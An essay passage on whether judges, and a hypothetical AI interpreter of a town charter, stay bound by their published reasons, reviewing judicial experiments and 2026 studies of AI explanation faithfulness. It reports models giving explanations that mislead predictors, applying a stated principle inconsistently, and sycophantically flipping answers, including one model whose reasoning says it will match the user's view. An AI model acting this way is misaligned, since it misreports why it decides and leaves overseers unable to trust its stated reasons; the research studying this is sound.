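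A constraint must therefore make some difference when the judge disagrees with it. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, says that a precedent has force only if a court needs a better reason to override it than it would have needed to decide the question differently in the first place. Suppose the interpreter comes to think, by a narrow margin, that seven weeks was too long to confine anyone during the flood. If it frees the residents in the next flood for that reason alone, the earlier ruling had no force. If it upholds the new confinement because only a serious mistake would justify a change, it has followed its earlier reason. A judge can therefore coherently bind herself, but this doesn't explain why she would keep to her earlier reason when she thinks she now has a better answer.

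The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster looked for the explanation outside the person's own mind. His model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) was Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. Ulysses has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast. He cannot undo the decision later, because other people are holding him to it.

Elster also suggested that an electorate might use a constitution to bind itself in advance, but he later withdrew this. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, quotes his retraction: "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". Elster had come to think that a constitution may bind other people rather than its makers, and that it may be unable to bind anyone.

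Both of these doubts apply to published reasons. A court's reasons often constrain judges who join years later and had no part in writing them. And a printed opinion can't bind anyone unless other people are willing to enforce it, as Ulysses' crew kept him tied to the mast.

Rothwell thinks Elster conceded too much. She argues that a real commitment need not be self-imposed, and that whether a person has one is often outside their control. This fits judges fairly well. A judge who explains a ruling usually just wants to decide the case, and her explanation counts later because courts treat it that way, not because she vowed to follow it. She therefore cannot cancel the commitment merely by changing her mind. She can still ignore it, and what happens then depends on other people.

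### What a judge loses by abandoning a reason

For most judges, the most obvious deterrent is the risk of reversal by a higher court. In a 1997 abortion case, Judge Garza of a federal appeals court applied Supreme Court precedent while regretting that it compelled a decision he believed was "inimical to the Constitution". Appeals make judges follow the reasons of higher courts, but they are less effective at making a judge follow her own, because an appeal court mainly checks whether she got the law right. If she contradicts what she wrote last year but is correct this time, she has little reason to fear reversal.

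The prospect of an appeal can also make judges explain less. China Justice Observer, a website about the Chinese legal system, reports that some Chinese judges write as little as possible because fuller reasons make their mistakes easier to find.

Colleagues can constrain a judge even where no appeal is likely. In the American federal appeals courts, three judges usually hear a case, and a later panel generally cannot overrule an earlier one; only a larger group of the court's judges can. A judge who regrets her own opinion therefore needs other judges' votes to overrule it. This is a partial answer to Hobbes, because the power to bind and the power to release belong to different groups within the same court. On the Supreme Court, the same majority can do both, but a justice who wants to drop an old reason may face a dissenter who will quote it.

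Scalia thought that concern for their reputation among lawyers and scholars, who would criticise them, kept judges to their rules. Schauer describes a wider audience, including other judges, casebook editors, bloggers, politicians and the serious press. He thinks the norms of judging are largely this audience's shared opinion about which judicial behaviour deserves praise. Reputation can only hold judges to their reasons if the audience cares more about consistency than about who won. A court that abandons an unpopular reason may well gain admirers, and *Shelley v. Kraemer* shows that a court can avoid a famous reason for years without suffering much.

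Judges may also follow earlier reasons out of habit. Edmundson (2007), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, compares them with folk dancers, who do the steps because those steps are the dance. A sense of obligation matters mainly to a dancer who is tired and wants to stop. He adds that judges often have no strong view about the right answer, particularly on technical questions, and that a precedent saves them from forming one. If he is right, much of the consistency in rulings comes from judges who were never tempted to depart from earlier reasons.

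Finally, a judge who openly rejects an earlier reason has to explain what was wrong with it, and lawyers will then ask which of her other reasons have the same fault. It is usually easier to say that the new case is different. If open reversals are very difficult, judges may therefore draw more strained distinctions instead of becoming more consistent.

The town's interpreter would face few of these pressures. It has no court above it, and copies of the same system are poor substitutes for independent colleagues because they may all be inclined to abandon the same reason at the same time. Writing an explanation takes it almost no effort. Its training might have produced something like a judge's habit of following earlier reasons, but the other pressures would have to come from the charter or the residents.

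### Whether writing reasons changes a decision

Having to write reasons may affect a judge's ruling even before anyone can quote those reasons. Zhuang Liu tested this in four experiments on 184 serving Chinese judges, reported in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu 2016). In one of the cases, a poor man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hit somebody, who spent 56 days in hospital. The law required him to pay for the victim's lost income, which was more than he could easily afford. The judges had to decide whether to reduce the amount.

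The two groups of judges differed only in whether they gave a verdict before or after writing their reasons. The judges who wrote first were more inclined to apply the law and less inclined to let sympathy reduce the award. Liu found similar effects when the arguments were in more formal legal language, and when the judges first had to define a difficult legal term unrelated to the case.

Liu tried to test the effect of publicity by telling some judges that law students at Peking University would read and discuss their decisions. These judges decided no differently from judges who had heard nothing about an audience. This is weak evidence against the reputation theory, because the students would not have known whose decisions they were reading, so the judges' reputations were not at risk. Liu also thought the stimulus might have been too weak.

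In a later article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) tried to make judges dislike a defendant. Judges who had to write reasons before deciding were significantly less affected than judges who went straight to a decision. But a compulsory pause for thought had a similar effect, so writing may help mainly by slowing judges down rather than by committing them to a principle.

Liu also tested what happens when somebody else writes the reasons, as a law clerk often does for a judge, and found that delegation reinforced the judges' biases. This might be because a judge who writes her own reasons can discover that the argument for her preferred outcome fails before she settles on it, whereas a clerk already knows the outcome and has to justify it.

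These results concern whether judges follow the law in the case before them. Liu did not have the judges decide a second case covered by the reasons they gave in the first, so his experiments cannot show whether people keep to reasons they have written.

Testing whether an earlier ruling influences later ones requires a sequence of cases. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, designed four preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) partly for this purpose. They call a case hard when the formal rule conflicts with the fair outcome, and easy otherwise. Among other things, they asked whether having to give reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule in a hard case. They say nobody had tested this before, although Liu's motorcycle case comes close.

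They also asked whether departing from the rule in a hard case affects how a court decides a later easy one, whether applying the rule in an easy case affects a later hard one, and how giving reasons changes each effect. A precedent weakens the rule if a court makes an exception for a sympathetic litigant and the exception then spreads to people with no such claim. But a court that applies the rule when the result seems fair may then feel obliged to apply it when the result seems unfair, and in that case the precedent has strengthened the rule. The flood ruling was an easy case by this definition, since the charter's wording and most people's sense of fairness both favoured the order, and its reason met no resistance until the infection case.

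### What moved judges and what they wrote

Other experiments compared what influenced judges' decisions with the explanations the judges gave. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case from an international tribunal. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether help directed at the war effort as a whole counted as aiding those crimes. The researchers varied which precedent each judge received and how sympathetic the general seemed.

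The precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges treated the unsympathetic general more harshly, even though the general's personal characteristics were legally irrelevant. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than those characteristics. Most of the judges nevertheless discussed the precedent in their written reasons, and many claimed to be following it.

Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the same appeal to 48 judges in China, where the Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions, apart from a small official selection. This time the study used three precedents. One was slightly unfavourable to the general, but a judge could distinguish it because it concerned an officer in the same organisation as the killers. Another was slightly favourable, but only in a passing remark. The third was extremely favourable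 because it was the tribunal's real decision to acquit this general, with the names and some details changed. A judge who followed it should have acquitted him.

| Precedent the judge received | Upheld conviction of unsympathetic general | Upheld conviction of sympathetic general | Upheld conviction overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unfavourable to him | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Slightly favourable | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 17 (82%) |
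| Strongly favourable | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The strong precedent seems to have made a large difference. If precedent had no effect, chance would produce differences this large only about 2 per cent of the time. The judges spent almost three minutes on the precedent and less than one on the statute. Yet only 14 of the 48 mentioned the precedent in their reasons, and six of those said they would not follow it. The pattern was much the same among the judges who never mentioned it.

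The paper calls this the exact opposite of the American result. That is true of what the judges wrote, but it is less clear whether they differed in what influenced them, because the American judges received only weak precedents. Weak precedents made hardly any difference in China either, so judges in both countries might ignore weak precedents and respond to strong ones.

The table also shows that five of six judges followed the strong precedent and acquitted when it helped a sympathetic general, but only one of four did when it helped an unsympathetic one. These numbers are far too small to prove anything, but they are what one would expect if judges find a precedent more persuasive when they already like the result.

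A much larger experiment casts doubt on the Chinese finding. In *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues tested 299 judges from seven countries, including China and the United States, on the same appeal and gave some of them the strong precedent. Across the whole group, precedent had a barely detectable effect, which the researchers estimated was smaller than that of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics.

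All these judges decided an unfamiliar question of international law anonymously, with no possibility of an appeal. The experiments therefore removed most of the pressures that might make a judge keep to earlier reasons, so they may underestimate how much precedent matters in an ordinary courtroom. They are better evidence about how well judges' written reasons reflect what influenced their decisions. Someone who read only those reasons would have concluded that precedent influenced the American judges and hardly affected the Chinese judges, and would probably have been wrong about both.

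### The legal realists' objection

Schauer describes the legal realists, American lawyers most active in the 1920s and 1930s, as believing that a judge usually prefers an outcome for reasons unrelated to precedent, then finds something among the many available cases to justify it. Karl Llewellyn, one of the best-known realists, taught students that lawyers read the precedents they want to avoid much more narrowly than the ones they want to use, and that both ways of reading are respectable.

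If the realists are right, published reasons come after the decision and so cannot explain it. Later research gives the realists a good deal of support. In a review, Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that judges rely heavily on intuition and tend to favour litigants who are sympathetic or similar to themselves, although they also consider judges excellent decision-makers on the whole. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges who had been influenced by improper factors could justify the result with a range of ordinary legal techniques.

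The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth tested whether U.S. Supreme Court justices follow precedents they disagree with. They studied justices who had dissented from a decision, because a justice who agrees with a precedent would vote the same way without it. When later cases raised the same issue, most of the dissenters kept voting as they had before. Schauer says that most such studies similarly conclude that the justices regularly claim to follow precedent but that it rarely explains the outcome.

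Edmundson thinks this is an exaggeration. He argues that a weak norm is still a norm, and compares precedent to baseball's infield fly rule, which umpires rarely apply and few people understand, but which is undoubtedly part of the game. He also points out that a precedent may be one of a judge's reasons even when she would have reached the same result without it.

The dissent studies show that justices seldom give up their own published views for those of their colleagues. A justice who dissents in one case and keeps dissenting for twenty years is ignoring the Court's reasons but following her own. She may feel committed to what she wrote, or her politics may simply not have changed, and we cannot tell which from her votes.

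Justice Potter Stewart was an exception. He dissented in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the contraceptives case. Eight years later, in *Roe v. Wade*, he joined the majority that struck down a ban on abortion, and explained in his opinion that he did so because he accepted *Griswold* as binding. Schauer names a few other justices who sometimes voted in a similar way, but regards them all as exceptions.

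### Holding a judge to a rationalisation

The obvious reply to the realists is that an insincere reason commits a judge as much as a sincere one, so litigants can still hold her to a justification she invented after deciding the case. This works only if someone uses the published reason against her, and it can fail in at least two ways.

The real influence on a ruling may never appear in print. If an AI interpreter keeps ruling for the administrator because of some tendency in its training, but explains each ruling by a different fact about the case, critics can hold it to each explanation but not to the unstated tendency that is deciding the cases. Similarly, the Chinese judges who apparently followed a precedent without mentioning it left no written record of its influence.

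The other is that a judge may easily avoid following her published reason when someone quotes it to her. She can presumably use the techniques that Liu and Li describe for justifying one result to distinguish that case from the next. In *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987), the Harvard law professor David Shapiro argued that the other limits on judges depend on honesty, because a constitution or a precedent restrains judges very little if they feel free to believe one thing about it and say another. This may be too pessimistic, since a dishonest reason can still embarrass the judge who gave it, though a judge who was willing to invent a reason will probably be willing to invent a distinction to avoid following it.

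The best evidence that published reasons can constrain later judges comes from a change in one court's rules. Most American courts say that a statement in an opinion is binding only if it was necessary to the outcome. Judges disagree about what "necessary" means, which gives them room to dismiss an inconvenient statement as dicta. In the early 2000s, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adopted a broader test. As Tyler (2020) describes it in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, the test treats any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case as a holding. The state courts of Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota use the same approach.

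Tyler illustrates the difference with a 2014 Supreme Court case about whether the president could fill vacant posts without the Senate's approval during a three-day break in its session. The Court said the president may make such appointments during breaks within a session, and may fill posts that were already vacant when the break began. It then held that three days was too short, so the appointments were invalid. The Court did not need the two statements in the president's favour to decide against him, so they would be dicta under the usual test. The Ninth Circuit's test would make them holdings.

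Tyler studied Ninth Circuit cases in which someone disputed whether a statement in one of the court's own precedents was a holding. The court was more likely to follow the statement after the change than before it. He also compared the Ninth Circuit with other federal appeals courts, accounted for the type of case and the judges' politics, and interviewed some of the judges anonymously.

The result suggests that judges are somewhat more likely to follow what their court has said when they lose one respectable way of avoiding it. This should surprise a thoroughgoing realist, who believes judges can always find a way round a precedent and so would expect it to hardly matter whether the court's rules call a sentence a holding. However, the mix of disputes may also have changed, since lawyers have less reason to argue that a statement is dicta once the definition of a holding is broad. The later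 panel also usually consisted of different judges from those who wrote the statement, so the study is about whether a court keeps to its reasons, and only occasionally about whether an individual judge keeps to hers.

A published rationalisation can constrain later decisions, but it seems to work best when the institution has already said that such statements count and when judges who want to escape one need other people's agreement. There is much less evidence that quoting a rationalisation is enough by itself. No experiment by Liu or by Spamann and his colleagues confronted a judge with her own earlier reason, so the most direct version of the claim is largely untested.

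Tyler warns that the Ninth Circuit's rule encourages judges to overreach, because a panel can make law on any issue in the case by ruling on it, even if the outcome does not depend on it. This may lower the quality of the court's rules and give more influence to judges with unusual views. Under this rule, the flood ruling's remark that a confinement should be judged by what it prevents would probably have been a holding, since the resident had raised the issue of length and the remark helped to resolve it. The residents confined in the infection case could not then have dismissed the remark as dicta, and the interpreter would have had to follow it or openly overrule it.

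## Whether an AI's stated reasons predict its later rulings

Researchers can test whether an AI system keeps to its reasons more easily than they can test whether a judge does. They can ask the system for a ruling and a reason, change one or two facts, ask again, and repeat this thousands of times. If the system keeps to its reasons, someone who has read them should predict its next ruling better than someone who has seen only the earlier ruling. Several papers from 2026 measure that difference.

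### How the test works

An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the system to its answer. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so many measure simulatability instead. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a system's decisions in related cases after reading its explanation of one decision. Faithful explanations should help an observer predict, but an invented explanation can also help if it matches the system's behaviour.

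Researchers could test the town's interpreter by giving it the flood case and recording its ruling and its reason. They would then write an altered case, such as the same flood with a ten-week confinement. A predictor, either a person or another AI model, would guess how the interpreter will rule on the altered case, once after seeing only the flood case and its ruling, and again after also reading the reason. The interpreter would then decide the altered case, and the researchers would score both guesses.

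*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two guesses, in slightly simplified notation, as P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′), where x is the original case, y is the system's answer to it, e is the explanation and x′ is the altered case. Only the second guess uses e, so any gain in accuracy should come from the explanation.

The system decides the altered case without seeing what it wrote about the original, so the test measures whether a reason describes how the system tends to decide when nobody reminds it of what it said. There is much less evidence about how a model responds when someone does remind it, as a lawyer would by quoting the flood ruling.

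### What an explanation adds

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In most tasks, a model had to classify a person from a short list of facts, for example by judging whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. One set contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For the classification tasks, the altered cases were other entries from the same data that differed in at most two facts. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases in total, with five AI models as predictors.

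When the predictors guessed GPT-5.2's answers, they were right 72.5 per cent of the time without its explanations and about 82 per cent with them. A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

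GPT-5.2's score is 9.55 ÷ 27.5, or about 35 per cent. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score would mean that they misled the predictors. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, and the smallest model scored lowest.

At best, then, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the model's answer to change too often, and correcting this accounted for some of the improvement. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent.

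Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, but only slightly. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. The difference was smallest for the Gemma 3 models, at 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. This seems right, but explanations from a model with no access to the decision also provided most of the benefit. The explanations seem to work mainly by giving a reasonable account of why anyone might choose that answer.

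The exceptions matter more for a court. For most models, between 5 and 10 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors, rising to 15 per cent for the smallest. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

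Wechsler's test would expose this sort of inconsistency. The stated principle covers both cases, the numbers are equal, and the only difference is one the principle treats as irrelevant. Someone who had read only the first explanation would have had no warning of the inconsistency. Explanations were also less useful for the moral dilemmas in general, where the average score was 6 per cent, against 43 per cent for diagnosing diabetes. For all the Gemma 3 models, explanations of moral choices made prediction worse.

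### Human readers and trained explanations

The residents reading an interpreter's rulings would be people, who seem to gain less from explanations than AI predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The study used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

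The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth present these results as evidence that explanations help people, but a reader who becomes much more confident and hardly more accurate may be worse off, particularly if she would otherwise have checked.

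The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. They did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. When the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned, they were often unsure what to infer. Sometimes a vivid detail led them away from a correct first guess. One explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. An interpreter whose rulings are meant to be predictable should probably state its criterion plainly and leave out illustrations.

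Developers could train a model to give more useful explanations than it ordinarily does. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models when their written reasoning allowed another AI to predict their answers to altered questions. In one version, the original question included a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and the altered question left it out. The reasoning therefore had to show whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

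Before this training, a monitor reading the reasoning of the model gpt-oss-120b on one set of logic questions detected 12 per cent of the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Afterwards, the monitor detected 87 per cent, with false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of the other cases. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and added that she thought it was not. In its reasoning, the trained model concluded that it was wrong and stated that it would adjust its response to match her opinion. It then answered that it was not wrong.

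The training made the model more open about deferring to the user but did not make it defer less. That openness would still be valuable in an AI interpreter, because a ruling that read "I uphold this order because the administrator wants it" would soon be overturned.

The training helped much less with ordinary variations of a question, raising the predictors' accuracy by about two points. Accuracy rose on some sets of questions, including professional law, but on the law questions predictors who never saw the reasoning improved as well. The model's answers there had become more regular, but its reasoning was no more informative. The skill learned on questions with hints also did not carry over to ordinary variations, and the models remained poor at admitting that a hint *against* an answer had influenced them. An interpreter would often need to admit such influence, since a resident's case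 usually consists of reasons against confining her.

### Why the studies disagree

The gains in these studies range from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

| Who made the predictions | Questions | Gain from reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model (Mayne and colleagues) | Classifications and moral dilemmas | 11.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model (Mayne and colleagues) | Classifications and moral dilemmas | 4.8 points |
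| Weaker AI judge (Hong and Roth) | General knowledge | About 31 points |
| Stronger AI judge (Hong and Roth) | General knowledge | About 15 points |
| 28 people (Hong and Roth) | General knowledge | 2 points |
| AI predictor, before training (Hase and Potts) | Moral questions about justice | 1.5 points |
| AI predictor, after training (Hase and Potts) | Moral questions about justice | 3 points |

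Part of the variation comes from the predictor. Strong predictors can often work out the answer for themselves, so an explanation helps them less. The AI judges in Hong and Roth's study could also decline to guess, and explanations may have raised their scores partly by making them more willing to guess.

The choice of altered questions matters at least as much. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer. This removed the easy cases, in which a predictor can succeed by answering the question itself, and only small gains remained. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) went further and examined models' unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended requests. Ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger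 ones, because the trained explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

Findings also differ on whether larger models explain themselves better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own answer would change, and larger models succeeded much more often. Mayne and colleagues found improvement with size among smaller open models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. Hase and Potts found that larger models were better only after the training. Making the next generation of models bigger may therefore not solve the problem.

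Explanations therefore seem to help most when a system behaves roughly as the reader already expected. The town's residents could easily predict a ruling on an ordinary flood without the published reasons. They would need those reasons to predict a surprising ruling, but the evidence that explanations help is weakest in such cases.

### How far these tasks are from constitutional rulings

The tests differ a good deal from constitutional interpretation. A heart patient in Mayne and colleagues' data has about ten recorded facts, such as being between 40 and 50 years old. These facts are not in dispute, and researchers can change two of them and know exactly what has changed. In the infection case, the dispute was about whether a danger ten months away was "imminent", and a researcher who altered the case would have to take a side on that or leave it open. None of the tests had a founding text,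 opposing parties or earlier rulings, and nothing indicated to the models that anyone would hold them to their explanations.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked for a reasoned decision. They used three sets of instructions: a bare request, an expert's step-by-step account of how the court reasons, and the court's own published guide. Three senior law students compared the model's decisions with the court's judgments in 22 cases.

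The expert's instructions improved the model's reasons. The students' average rating for how fully it dealt with each step rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But the model agreed with the court in 17 of the 22 cases with those instructions and in 18 without them. A program that always answered "violation" would also have agreed in 17. With so few cases, a difference of one is not meaningful, and the study measured agreement with the court rather than with the model's own earlier reasons. Still, the reasons improved while the decisions stayed much the same, so an outsider should be wary of treating a well-argued opinion as evidence that the ruling is sound.

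### What developers disclose

Developers have not filled this gap. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a technical report released with the model: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." That statement is now about a year old. Mayne and colleagues say that older tests stopped working because they relied on misleading a model with a planted hint, which works less often on newer models. Their own method is one way to test faithfulness, although they accept that an average score cannot give the assurance that a safety-critical use may need.

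OpenAI does not show outsiders the full internal reasoning of its models. Raina and colleagues paid for between about 1,700 and 3,600 tokens (short pieces of text) of hidden reasoning per case, more than the visible opinion contained. They could see only a short summary of it, and with the bare request even the summary was empty half the time. They treated the hidden reasoning as a court's private deliberations and assessed only the opinion, as is normal for a human court, although the model's reasoning took place on a company's computers.

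Publishing the interpreter's full internal reasoning might be less useful for predicting its rulings than one would expect. When Mayne and colleagues tested Qwen 3 models, the short explanation written for the user predicted later answers better than the raw reasoning did, perhaps because the raw reasoning was about five times as long and its useful part was harder to find. The town could reasonably rely on the published opinion for everyday use and require the interpreter to preserve the full record for investigators.

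### Rulings that depend on the advocate

The arguments an interpreter hears may also change both its ruling and the reason it publishes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this effect using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four AI models wrote arguments for each side as advocates. Twenty set-ups of other or similar models then decided the cases, with the advocates randomly assigned to the two sides.

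The better advocate in a pair won between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge model. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

This is not necessarily a fault, because a hearing would be pointless if the judge never changed her mind. Suttle and Lillis do not claim to know how persuadable a judge should be, and they did not test human judges for comparison. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100, so the quality of an argument is also open to dispute.

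The effect of argument order is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis presented the same two arguments in the opposite order, the leading commercial models changed the winner in 11 to 18 per cent of cases. The worst performer, a small model with very little reasoning, changed it in 58 per cent. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that models occasionally named a winner that contradicted the reasoning they had just given.

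So the first ruling on a hard question may depend partly on which side had the better lawyer or spoke first. The interpreter publishes a reason for that ruling, and the reason binds everyone with a similar case. If the first resident confined during a flood argues weakly, the second resident could lose her case as a result.

### An interpreter without a memory

By default, a language model doesn't remember its earlier rulings, as a human judge usually does. It reads whatever its operator supplies, produces an answer, and starts the next case with the same internal settings. In the town, the interpreter cited the flood ruling in the infection case, so somebody must have supplied it. Otherwise, the interpreter would have decided the case as if it had never ruled on a confinement.

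The operator can also run many copies at once, each hearing a different resident's case. The copies have the same training but may rule differently, because models usually generate text with some randomness. When Suttle and Lillis repeatedly gave their models the same case with no arguments, the models returned their usual answer between 71 and 97 per cent of the time. Even at 97 per cent, about three in every hundred residents would get a different result by chance.

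Models also stay in service for only a short time. Google withdrew one of the judge models, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments, so they had to repeat some trials with its successor. A constitutional interpreter might be used for decades, and its operator could retrain or replace the underlying model many times in that period.

It is therefore unclear what a published reason could bind. The model that wrote it may have no record of it, another copy may decide the next case, and a different model may decide cases next year. Someone has to carry the commitment from one case to the next, and there are at least three ways to do it.

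### Supplying the earlier rulings

The most direct way is to include the case base in the interpreter's input whenever it decides a case. Every copy can receive the same record, as can a new model on its first day, and residents can read it. If the interpreter openly overrules a decision, the operator can mark that decision as overruled, and the change takes effect at once.

If the interpreter has decided 10,000 cases, a search program will probably choose which of them the interpreter reads closely when it decides a new one. An earlier reason that the search misses will have no effect on the new ruling, even if it covers the case exactly. The residents should therefore be able to see which earlier rulings the interpreter was given and add any that the search left out.

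Reading an earlier ruling also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case without hearing any arguments, then gave it an argument only for the side it had ruled against. Sometimes the argument came in a new request that left out the model's earlier decision, and sometimes the model could see that decision. One would expect a model to be more reluctant to change its answer when it could see that answer.

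GPT-5.1 behaved that way. In its lower reasoning setting, it switched sides in 19 per cent of cases when it saw only the argument and in 6 per cent when it also saw its own ruling. The Claude models switched more often when they saw their earlier ruling. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning allowances, switched in 11 per cent of cases without the ruling and in 55 per cent with it. Claude Haiku 4.5, without extended reasoning, switched in 29 per cent of cases without the ruling and in 88 per cent with it.

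Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. In a conversation, an argument against the model's last answer looks like a complaint from the user. The effect might well disappear if both sides argued and the earlier ruling appeared as an official document, but they did not test this. They also reopened the same case rather than presenting a new one. Even so, the result gives developers reason not to assume that a model will treat its past words as a commitment. They would need to test each model, since two leading models moved in opposite directions.

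A model may also read the record, accept that it applies, and distinguish it badly, as Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues' tests on trade secret cases suggest.

### Training on the earlier rulings

The operator could instead train the interpreter on its past rulings and reasons until it tends to decide the same way. This would avoid the problem of selection, because the model would not need to look anything up. It might also make the copies agree more often. Hase and Potts found more regular answers to law questions after training, which is a small sign that this is possible, although they did not train the model on precedents.

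However, nobody can tell from a model's internal settings whether it still follows the flood ruling. If the interpreter overruled that decision, the operator would have to retrain the model, and could not be sure that retraining had removed the old reason or left everything else unchanged. Hase and Potts's training did not carry over from one type of question to another, which suggests that a model trained on rulings about floods and infections might not apply their reasons to an earthquake.

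Developers could train models to give explanations that make their behavior predictable. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outsider can use it to predict the model, so that explanations "constrain user expectations about future behavior". The paper's example is a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and openly says that this is its rule. The explanation predicts the model's refusals well, even though the rule is foolish. Similarly, an interpreter that upheld every confinement order and said so would be perfectly predictable. Such training can make a system's reasons more accurate, but someone still has to judge whether they are good reasons under the charter.

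Who controls the training also matters, because retraining lets the operator change how the interpreter reads the charter without publishing a ruling. The operator might be the administrator's own office. Supplying a record instead leaves a list of documents that residents can check.

### Enforcement by an outside body

An outside body could hold the interpreter to its reasons whatever model was in use. It would keep the official record, hear complaints that a ruling contradicted an earlier reason, and set the ruling aside if the interpreter could not explain the difference. Elster's Ulysses similarly relied on his crew to hold him to his earlier decision. The interpreter wouldn't need to remember anything or be inclined to be consistent.

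Holding the interpreter to its stated reasons requires reviewers who can tell when it has departed from one. Like Hong and Roth's volunteers, reviewers who read the interpreter's explanations might become more confident that they understand it without understanding it much better. Before relying on its account of why two cases differ, they should test it themselves with altered cases. They could also have it decide each disputed case twice, reversing the order of the arguments the second time, and send the case to a human panel if the two results conflict.

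An outside body is slow and expensive, and it can act only on cases that somebody brings to it or it chooses to examine. It would work best if the interpreter were also given a record of its earlier reasons, because the interpreter could then follow them before anyone had to enforce them. Training could make it easier to follow and enforce those reasons, but it seems a poor substitute for either the record or the outside body, because residents cannot quote a commitment that exists only inside a model.

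### The model or the office

A new judge inherits her court's reasons because the commitment belongs to the office. The case for treating an AI interpreter the same way is stronger. The system runs as many copies, and it would be absurd to tell a resident that she cannot rely on a ruling because a different copy wrote it.

If commitments belonged to the model, the operator could also cancel all of them by installing a new model. An administrator who disliked the interpreter's rulings could order an upgrade instead of persuading it to overrule them.

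However, evidence that an interpreter keeps to its stated reasons applies only to the model that was tested. Suppose five years of testing have shown residents that the interpreter's explanations are reliable in cases about floods but poor in cases about infections. When a new model takes over, the old rulings still count, but the test results describe only the old model. The new model may follow the same record more closely or hardly at all.

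Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models and found that an outside model's explanation predicted a model's behavior almost as well as the model's own, provided that both had given the same answer. An old interpreter's reasons may therefore be a fair guide to a successor that would have decided the same cases in the same way, but they would be a poor guide where the two would have disagreed. The town would want to identify those disagreements before the new model took over.

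Before appointing a model as interpreter, the town can have it decide all the old cases without seeing the earlier outcomes. The town would not have this advantage with a human judge, because a candidate for a judgeship can decline to say how she would have decided an old case. The town could then publish a list of the old rulings the model disagreed with and require it to follow those rulings until it openly overruled them.

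## How rulings consistent with one another can still depart from the text

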